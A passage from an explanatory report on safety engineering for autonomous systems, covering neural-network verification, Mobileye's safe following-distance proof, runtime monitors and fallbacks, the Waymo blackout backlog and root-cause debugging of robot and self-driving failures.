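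Finding $h$ is easy here but hard for a system with many variables. Researchers now train a neural network to serve as $h$ and then try to prove that it meets the conditions everywhere. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between programs that attempt such proofs. One set of problems contained 12 such networks, for control tasks with two to six variables. The best programs proved that six of the networks met the conditions and the other six did not.

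Another set of problems concerned the stability of a small drone. Two programs settled all 80 properties, and no other settled more than nine. However, the designers had replaced the drone's physics with a small network trained to approximate it, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

### A following distance with a proof

The best-known proof about driving comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aimed to prove that a self-driving car would never cause a crash. They ruled out promising that it would never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop other cars from hitting it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, states five common-sense rules mathematically, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given,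 not taken".

For the first of these, the minimum safe gap behind another car is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{accel}}$ until it responds and then brakes at only $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, while the front car brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear car covers, and the last is the distance that the front car covers.

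Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph). The taxi behind responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared until then, and afterwards brakes at 4 or more. The car in front brakes at no more than 8. The safe gap is

$$10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 = 40.4 \text{ metres}.$$

The proof works by induction. While the gap is safe, there is nothing to prove. At the moment it stops being safe, the taxi still has just enough room to respond and brake, so it can't hit the car in front before it either stops or has a safe gap again. The same argument then applies from that point, so the proof covers a journey of any length. When several vehicles are nearby, the taxi calculates an acceleration limit for each one and stays within the strictest.

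If the car in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the required gap rises to 45.4 metres. A taxi that keeps 40.4 metres is then 5 metres short, so the guarantee no longer applies. In the worst case, the taxi hits the stopped car at about 14 mph. It may well avoid a crash, because a taxi that can actually brake at 6 metres per second squared would need a gap of only 27 metres.

Assuming that cars can stop instantly would remove the problem but increase the gap between cars to 65.4 metres. With cars 5 metres long, this would cut a lane's capacity from about 1,600 cars an hour to about 1,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers. That seems right, because the choice trades safety against road capacity and affects everyone who uses the road.

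The guarantee also depends on how other people drive, because the proof requires every vehicle in the scenario to satisfy certain constraints (*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, 2024). In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) values the approach more for breaking safety down into conditions that people can check than for teaching a car to drive.

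One of those conditions is that the taxi measures the gap accurately. If its sensors overestimate the gap by 5 metres, the result is the same as if the car in front braked at 10. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with this by having at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving can then support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. The arithmetic is plausible, since by the rule of three, 100,000 hours without a dangerous error gives each system an upper bound of 3 such errors per 100,000 hours, and squaring that hourly rate gives roughly one in a billion. But sensors, like separately written programs, may not fail independently. Thick fog can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time.

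### Neural networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that proves properties of neural networks. They tried it on 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movement of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

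Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron outputs its input if that is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But there are $2^{300}$ possible patterns of on and off neurons. Reluplex avoided checking most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when it had to. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

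In 2026 three programs in the competition settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. But these properties concern one instruction at a time, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give a series of instructions that brings two aircraft together.

The best current programs for verifying neural networks calculate bounds on each neuron's output and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. For example, a network might output $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$, where $x$ is between 0 and 2. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the calculated bounds on the output are −1 and 2. These are too loose to prove that the output is never negative, but splitting the problem at $x = 1$ gives a proof. When $x$ is below 1, the second term is 0 and the first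 is at least 0, so the output is not negative. When $x$ is 1 or more, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so the output is again not negative.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. By 2026 the competition had grown to 11 teams and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems, although nearly a third of the total came from one set of tiny sentence classifiers. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

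| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable instruction scores | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for rephrased sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to selected pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to all pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
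| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters isn't a good guide to difficulty. The large image classifier was manageable partly because some of its properties changed only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but have a more complicated structure. (Their designers also removed the easiest problems, so the 77 failures make the programs look a little worse than they are.)

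For driving, the traffic-sign results are the most discouraging. In 36 of 45 cases, the winner found a small change that altered the label, and it did not prove that the label was stable under such changes in any of the other nine.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such network labels 84% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% of them that the label stays the same under changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures are 57% and 35%. A classifier that is wrong on 43% of photographs is too inaccurate to use in a taxi. The proofs also cover only small changes to particular photographs.

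### When verified systems fail

The programs that check networks also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

A wrong proof is especially hard to notice. A program called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner, but gave ten wrong answers on other sets of problems. The designers of the vision-transformer problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have matched ACT's result. Readers can't tell from the scores whether ACT was better than the winner or mistaken. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each program to produce a proof that a separate checker can confirm.

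Another problem is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the 32-bit format that networks commonly use, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so even the order of the additions can change the result. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took a network that a verifier had certified as robust and searched for images where rounding changed its answer. They found images that the running network misclassified even though the proof had ruled this out.

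The competition's organisers tightened their rules on rounding in 2026 but couldn't remove the problem. A counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 now earns full marks but doesn't count against a program that proved the property. In a set of 50 problems on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties, while another program found counterexamples to 17. That makes 51 results for 50 problems, so both programs received full marks for opposite answers on at least one problem.

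Fonseca and colleagues found bugs with more ordinary causes where verified distributed systems met unverified code, such as the code that handles files and network messages. Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The equivalent in a taxi would be a correct following-distance rule that receives speeds in miles per hour when it expects metres per second. At 45 mph, the rule would keep much too large a gap, which is merely annoying. But if the mistake affected only the speed of the car in front, the rule would calculate a gap of zero.

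### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to advanced AI systems. A verifier would use a world model and a safety specification to prove that a system is safe, or to put an upper bound on the probability of harm. The paper ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through black-box simulators and models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications are ranked from 0 to 7. The following-distance rule would be at level 3, because people wrote it by hand for one limited property. A level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in every context.

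Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. No drone comes with a proof that it won't crash, and Dickson argues that such a proof would be so valuable that somebody would have produced one if it were practical. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But this covered only bugs in the code, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

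Dickson also doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a whole human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The simulation would also need data about its starting state. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

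Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can give an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting the temperature, as long as the limit is correct. Martinez Suñe added that the proposal doesn't require a zero failure rate, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Another commenter thought Dickson had attacked an unnecessarily ambitious version of the idea. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens, for example, doesn't require simulating a body.

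These are good replies to the argument about simulation. The following-distance rule already works this way, since it needs a limit on how hard the driver in front can brake but no model of the driver's brain. Tyres and brakes provide that limit, but a critic of Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce one for human psychology, and there is no obvious physical equivalent for what a chatbot might persuade somebody to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests giving each person a set of possible behaviours and checking that the system is safe for all of them. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading an answer, hardly any answer would pass.

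Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods, and Ammann replies that short guarantees can still be useful. The paper gives a simple formula for this. If the world model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof over $n$ steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With ten steps a second and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the chance that the model is wrong at some point is about 0.01% over ten seconds and 3.5% over an hour. Replacing an hour-long guarantee with 360 ten-second ones doesn't help by itself, because the risks still add up to 3.5%. The shorter guarantees help if the system can detect that the model was wrong and move to a safe state before the next period begins. Ammann's reply includes this kind of monitoring and a simpler backup controller.

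The paper's most general defence is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but an explicit assumption can still be impossible to check. The proposal looks strongest for machines that can do harm only through a few measurable quantities, such as speed and distance. For systems that act mainly by influencing people, Dickson's argument is stronger so far.

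### What cheap proofs change

Proofs used to take a lot of work. The original proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years and covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems became able to write long proofs that a program such as Lean can check step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

AI can also write the verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 regular problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers, though nobody has proved Vibecheck itself correct. Dickson predicted in 2024 that advances in AI would probably not help formal verification much until it was too late. That now looks too pessimistic about the work of writing proofs and tools.

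If proofs were easier to produce, engineers could re-verify every software release and cover more of the surrounding code. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that systems restricted to verified tools would struggle to compete with generally capable AI.

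The specification still has to be right, even when the proof is easy to produce. If an AI system translates an English rule into mathematics and leaves out a condition, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Somebody who understands trains or taxis has to read that statement, and reading it may become the slowest part of the work.

Engineers also need evidence for the world model. An AI system could probably prove the following-distance theorem in minutes, but engineers would still have to measure how hard other cars brake. If they record 3,000 emergency stops on the roads where the taxi will drive, and none exceeds 8 m/s², they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 emergency stops there exceeds that rate. If they record even one stop at 10 m/s², they have to increase the gap to 45.4 metres or accept a weaker claim.

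## Guarding the system while it runs

No matter how many emergency stops engineers record, a driver in front of the taxi may brake harder than in any of them, but the taxi can measure the braking as it happens and respond. Runtime assurance is the general form of this protection. When the runtime monitor raises an alarm, a switch transfers control from the main controller to the fallback. Engineers can then use a main controller that nobody has proved safe, as long as they can prove enough about the parts that guard it.

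### A simple controller behind a complex one

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small verified guard lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. If the fast program finishes in time, the guard checks that the list is in order, which takes much less work than sorting it. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program is replaced by a person sorting by hand.

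Steering and braking are harder to guard because nobody can check whether a command is "correct" before the taxi carries it out. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, a monitor instead predicts what state each command from the main controller would leave the machine in. If the fallback could still recover from that state, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

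Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions where the secondary controller is stable.

Engineers still have to verify that faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the guard, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works despite any faults the engineers have assumed.

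Aviation has a standard for this arrangement, F3269, from the standards body ASTM. The *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the reasoning behind the current edition. The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the level of assurance that the main function would otherwise have needed. Every condition in which the main function operates must also have a monitor that can detect when the function misbehaves and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the engineers must build it or exclude that condition.

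The standard also lets engineers upgrade the main function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is useful because software updates weaken the evidence from earlier driving. If an update changes only the main controller, the evidence about the guard still applies.

### Switching while the fallback can still recover

The monitor must switch to the fallback while the system is still inside the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's seminar slides on Sha's 2001 paper, compares waiting until the system is about to break a safety limit to trying to prevent a collision by stopping a car just before it hits a wall.

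Suppose a taxi is travelling at 13.4 metres a second (30 mph) towards a stopped bus, and its fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Detecting the danger, switching and building up brake pressure take half a second in total. In the worst case, the faulty main controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time. Mobileye's following-distance formula, with the vehicle in front already stopped, gives the smallest gap at which the fallback can safely take over. It is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance:

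$$(6.7 + 0.25) + 17.3 = 24.2 \text{ metres}.$$

With the delay, a taxi that starts with a 25-metre gap stops less than one metre from the bus, instead of 10 metres from it. If the monitor triggered braking only when the gap was 15 metres, which is the stopping distance with no delay, the taxi would hit the bus at about 24 mph.

When to switch depends on the fallback as well as on the danger. If engineers design the fallback to brake at only 3 metres per second squared so that it also works on oily roads, it has to take over at 41.5 metres. On a dry road, it would then interrupt many approaches that the main controller was handling well.

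According to Foo's slides, this should seldom be a problem, because a simple controller is usually stable over a wider range of states than a complex one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, are less optimistic, because the main controller can use only the region that engineers have managed to certify for the fallback, which may be much smaller than the region where the fallback works. Their method certifies several fallbacks in advance, then chooses between them and constructs the safe region to suit the current conditions. For a taxi, that would mean 24 metres on a dry road and 41.5 on an oily one, provided that something detects the oil.

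The engineers must also decide when to hand control back to the main controller. If it regains control as soon as the gap is 24.3 metres, it may accelerate again, and control will then switch between the two controllers several times a second. Engineers usually prevent this by waiting until the system is well inside the recovery region.

### Rules, unfamiliar inputs and predicted failures

In the bus example, the monitor needs only a gap and a speed. Other dangers are harder to measure, and engineers look for them with three main kinds of monitor.

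Runtime verification uses a monitor to check the running system against written rules. A rule in temporal logic might require that whenever a pedestrian is within 10 metres of the taxi's path, the taxi's speed falls below 5 metres a second within one second. Unlike a proof, the monitor covers only what actually happens, so it needs little computing power. *SENTIL* (2026) reports a monitor that checked 60 rules 85 times a second on a cheap Raspberry Pi 4 computer, without missing a deadline, during a two-hour drive in a physical autonomous vehicle.

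A rule can miss a danger that its writers left out. In one example in *SENTIL*, a vehicle at a crowded junction stayed within its permitted sideways error, so it did not violate a fixed rule. But the pedestrians' movements were uncertain, and the calculated chance of a collision in the next ten seconds was 6%. This violated a second rule, which required at least a 99% chance of avoiding a collision.

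Rules also depend on accurate inputs. If the taxi's software doesn't detect a pedestrian, it can break the rule about pedestrians without registering a violation. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes monitors that estimate the quantities in a rule from camera images and put a statistical bound on the error. The bound held on recorded Waymo driving data, but such bounds generally assume that future images resemble the ones used for calibration.

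Detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare what the system senses with its training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple detector for software that finds runways in photographs taken during landing. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and raises an alarm if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. If each check rejected 1% of ordinary images, the four together could reject up to 4%.

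Such a detector can reject a strange image that the software would have handled correctly or, more seriously, accept an ordinary image that the software gets wrong. A failure predictor instead tries to predict the software's mistakes, usually by learning from past failures.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared the two approaches on software that finds people in photographs. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested a failure predictor on three models that control simulated robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that the monitor assigns a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

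| Monitor | Familiar photographs or tasks | New styles of image or new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Three unfamiliar-input detectors, for missed people | 52–54% | 52–69% |
| Failure predictor, for missed people | 93% | 80% |
| Failure predictor, robot model π0 | 95% | 91% |
| Failure predictor, robot model π0-FAST | 81% | 86% |
| Failure predictor, robot model OpenVLA | 75% | 63% |

On familiar photographs, the unfamiliar-input detectors were barely better than guessing at detecting when a person had been missed, since a person can be hard to see even in an ordinary photograph. The failure predictor had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled mistakes, while the detectors were trained only on successes. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on an unfamiliar-input detector alone.

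The predictor did not catch every failure. Without it, the software found 64% of the people in the familiar photographs. With the alarm threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the software found 85% of the people in the photographs that the predictor accepted, so it still missed about one in seven. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, the share found rose only from 66% to 71%.

The robot results show how much a predictor depends on the system it monitors. Ma and colleagues found that π0 tended to repeat failed grasps, π0-FAST swung its arm about, and OpenVLA often froze. A new release of a taxi's software might also fail in a new way, so engineers should test the monitor again whenever they change the main controller.

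### When most alarms are false

None of these scores reflects how rare failures are. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses two measures that are more practical for a monitor that runs continuously: the delay before it detects a change and the average time between false alarms.

Suppose a taxi meets a hazard that it can't handle once every 10,000 hours. Its monitor detects 99% of these hazards and raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours. Over 10,000 hours there are on average 0.99 real alarms and 10 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

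$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+10} = 9\%.$$

A fleet of 4,000 such taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 4 real alarms and 40 false ones every day, so about 9% of the alarms would be real. Detecting every hazard would hardly change that percentage. To make half the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one every 10,000 hours of driving.

Whether a taxi should act on an alarm that is probably false depends on what the fallback does. Suppose every real hazard leads to a crash unless the taxi responds. If the fallback is an emergency stop, and one stop in ten causes the car behind to hit the taxi, then responding to the 11 alarms prevents 0.99 crashes on average and causes 1.1. Slowing down gently might prevent only half the crashes, but if it causes a crash only once in 1,000 times, it is clearly worth doing. So it makes sense to have two thresholds, with the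 taxi slowing down on weak evidence and braking hard only on strong evidence.

Lowering a threshold to catch the last few hazards can add many false alarms. If it raises detection from 99% to 99.9% but makes false alarms ten times as common, the taxi has 10,000 extra false alarms for each extra hazard it detects.

A second monitor can help by checking the first one's alarms. If it confirms 99% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 91% of confirmed alarms are real. This calculation assumes that the two monitors don't make the same mistakes. Confirmation also takes time, and another half-second of delay would move the switching point in the bus example from 24 to 34 metres.

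*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether alarms were worth acting on for simulated robot arms. The researchers saved the simulator's state at points throughout each attempt at a task, then restarted it from those points more than 128,000 times to compare different responses. For one robot model, 66 attempts had failed. Only 14 of them had any point from which carrying on had at least about an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm stops, releases the object if necessary and backs away before trying again, raised this to 34. For the other 32, there was no good way to rescue the attempt, even with a perfectly timed alarm.

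The robot could also abandon the attempt and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that one reset is equivalent to ten typical successful attempts. One monitor, which watched for a lack of progress, flagged failing attempts at step 133 on average. Stopping there instead of at the 220-step limit saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot gave up an attempt that would have worked. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 correct alarms.

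With 14% of attempts failing, that monitor would help only if it raised false alarms on no more than 1% of successful attempts. The engineers had aimed for 5%, and the rate in the final test was 7%, so the robot would have done better without the monitor. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the start, the limit would be only 2.0–3.3%, depending on the robot model and when the false alarms came.

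These failures only waste time, though. A taxi monitor that prevents serious injuries can be worth using even with far more false alarms, as long as the fallback is itself safe.

### A fallback for fighter pilots

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, reverses the usual roles. The pilot is the main controller that nobody can verify, and the software is the fallback. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the software pulls it up. (F3269 allows a person to fill either role, and its first worked example is a ground collision avoidance system.)

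The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The system was still in service in March 2026, when Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed technicians in New Mexico working on its components.

In one case described by Fighter Sweep, the system took over from a student pilot who had blacked out, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Just under 30 seconds passed between loss of control and recovery. Pilots who black out from high acceleration can stay incapacitated for much longer than that, so the recovery could not depend on the student waking up.

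According to Air Combat Command, the laboratory's tests included 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 0.2% per pull-up in similar conditions. The number of lives saved is impressive, but calculating a detection rate would also require counting the crashes the system failed to prevent.

The problem suits runtime assurance unusually well. The monitor can predict a collision from the aircraft's movement and a map of the terrain. The fallback is a single pull-up into sky that is nearly always empty, whereas a driverless taxi in traffic has no escape route as dependable. A needless pull-up is also usually harmless, at least outside combat.

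### When stopping blocks the street

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that it affected 130,000 customers at one point. Videos showed Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing after the traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waiting taxis added to the congestion.

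This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute between them. On a normal day, with 10 requests a minute, taxis hardly ever wait. If an outage raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 taxis are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. Stationary taxis also make traffic worse, which may lead other taxis to ask for help.

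Stopping to ask for help is a reasonable fallback for one confused taxi, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds do it at once, because they can block ambulances and fire engines. With the remote workers overloaded, some taxis had no adequate fallback for the condition they were operating in. That would be a gap under the aviation standard's rule on coverage, though the rule doesn't apply to Waymo.

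Waymo paused its service in the area during the outage and had its taxis pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in stages. Afterwards it began a fleet-wide software update that gives the taxis information about regional power cuts, so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 of them had already taken.

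The update should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the taxis can usually manage without them. But fewer confirmations give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. To judge that trade-off, Waymo would need to know how often its remote workers overruled a taxi at a dark junction, and its account doesn't include that number.

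The update also deals with only one cause of a sudden rush of requests. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require some proof that the taxis would handle an earthquake properly. That seems fair, since an earthquake could cut power, damage roads and fill the streets with emergency vehicles all at once.

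### What a remote helper cannot see

A remote worker can be a good fallback when the taxi has somewhere safe to wait, and may recognise a construction worker's gesture that is new to the software. But nobody can answer a request within the half-second available in the bus example, so the taxi needs an automatic fallback for urgent dangers.

The worker and the taxi can also fail for the same reason. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that copies of a system share its design faults, so a backup should use different methods or different sensors. A remote worker uses a different method, human judgment, but generally sees the street through the taxi's sensors. If a van hides a pedestrian from the cameras, neither the worker nor the taxi can see the pedestrian. A worker can also misjudge what is in plain view, as one did in Austin.

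They also depend on the same communications. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo blamed the backlog for the delays and did not mention the networks. Still, one power cut can disable a junction's traffic lights and a taxi's connection at the same time, so operators shouldn't treat these failures as independent.

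So a taxi should have a safe plan for when it gets no answer. It could ask for help before it enters a junction, wait where it isn't blocking a lane, and park after a fixed time if nobody replies. Operators can rehearse this on a closed course by cutting the connection to some taxis while overloading the remote workers with simulated requests from the rest.

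## Finding the cause of a failure

A fallback can stop a failure from hurting anyone, but it leaves the fault in place, so the failure can recur. Preventing that requires finding the cause, which is often hard because the software may have run thousands of times without trouble, and the conditions that made it fail may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

### One collision and two suspects

Suppose a hospital uses wheeled robots to carry linen, and on the afternoon of 25 October one of them drives into a laundry trolley in a corridor. A nurse reports the collision 15 minutes later and says that the robots received new software that morning.

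Many investigations start with incident reports like this one, which are seldom complete. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the reports that reach the software team for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. A typical report gives a visible symptom, such as an unexpected stop, but not what happened beforehand. The recorded time can be several minutes late, and some reports include a theory about the cause, which may be wrong. Many failures also go unreported. If the robot had only brushed the trolley, the only evidence might have been a jolt recorded by its motion sensor, so it's worth having software search the logs for jolts and sudden stops.

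Next, a technician saves the sensor recordings, the messages between parts of the software, the software version and all the settings before the robot overwrites them. The technician also photographs the corridor before anyone moves the trolley. The recording shows that the robot never braked, which rules out worn brakes and leaves two possible causes. The update may have introduced a bug, or low sun through the window at the end of the corridor may have dazzled the depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view.

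The engineers then try to reproduce the collision in a simulator. One replay isn't enough. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeating the same simulated scenario may give a different result, and that even the order in which the operating system schedules tasks can affect the result. So the engineers run 20 replays without changing anything, and then 20 more for each change they want to test.

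| What the engineers change | Collisions in 20 replays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 |
| They restore the previous software | 13 |
| They remove the sun | 0 |
| They keep the sun, but the software treats missing depth readings as obstacles | 0 |

The update made no noticeable difference. Its timing was a coincidence, because the afternoon sun lines up with this corridor for only about a week in late October and again in mid-February.

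The sun triggers the failure, but the fault is in the software. When sunlight dazzles the depth camera, the camera returns no reading, and the software treats a missing reading as empty space. The test in the last row of the table checks this by changing only that rule. A blind on the window would stop these collisions, but the robot might still drive into a glass door or a polished steel cabinet, which can also produce missing readings. The engineers should therefore search the whole fleet's logs for times when a robot drove towards a patch of missing readings, as they might find dozens of unreported near misses.

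The number of replays needed depends on how often the failure recurs. If the unchanged robot had collided in only 5% of replays, 20 clean replays after a change would mean little, since they would have a 36% chance of occurring even if the change had no effect. By the rule of three, the engineers would need about 60 clean replays.

### Changing the scene, then the software

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye et al., 2024) automates most of this procedure for self-driving cars. In its main example, LAV, an open-source research system, stops for no obvious reason in the middle of a simulated roundabout, where a car behind could hit it.

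ROCAS replays the accident, then changes the scene but not the software, looking for the smallest change that prevents the accident. It can alter the speed, position or colour of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the weather. Here, removing a red truck is enough, so the truck is the trigger.

That gives two nearly identical runs, one with the accident and one without. ROCAS compares the messages between the software's modules in the two runs and looks for the first module whose messages suddenly diverge by more than the usual noise. It then puts the truck back and changes that module's settings. In LAV, a neural network estimates the probability that the car needs to brake, and the car brakes if the estimate is above a threshold of 0.1. The estimate is normally close to zero when there is no red light, but from that angle the truck looked enough like a red light to raise it to about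 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let the car drive through the roundabout, but raising the car's maximum speed made no difference.

Both searches must leave the seconds before the accident almost unchanged, because otherwise ROCAS could prevent any collision by never letting the car move.

Comparing the messages saves a lot of time. Baidu's driving system, Apollo, has 1,114 settings, and limiting the search to one of its four main modules excludes about 86% of them on average. A search through all the modules failed to find the responsible setting within 12 hours.

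Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, and for ten of the types it found a setting responsible for the accident. Accidents of the other two types happened because the software lacked a feature, such as any way to avoid a car approaching from the side, so no setting could have prevented them. Three of the 12 types account for 116 of the accidents, so the test is narrower than it sounds.

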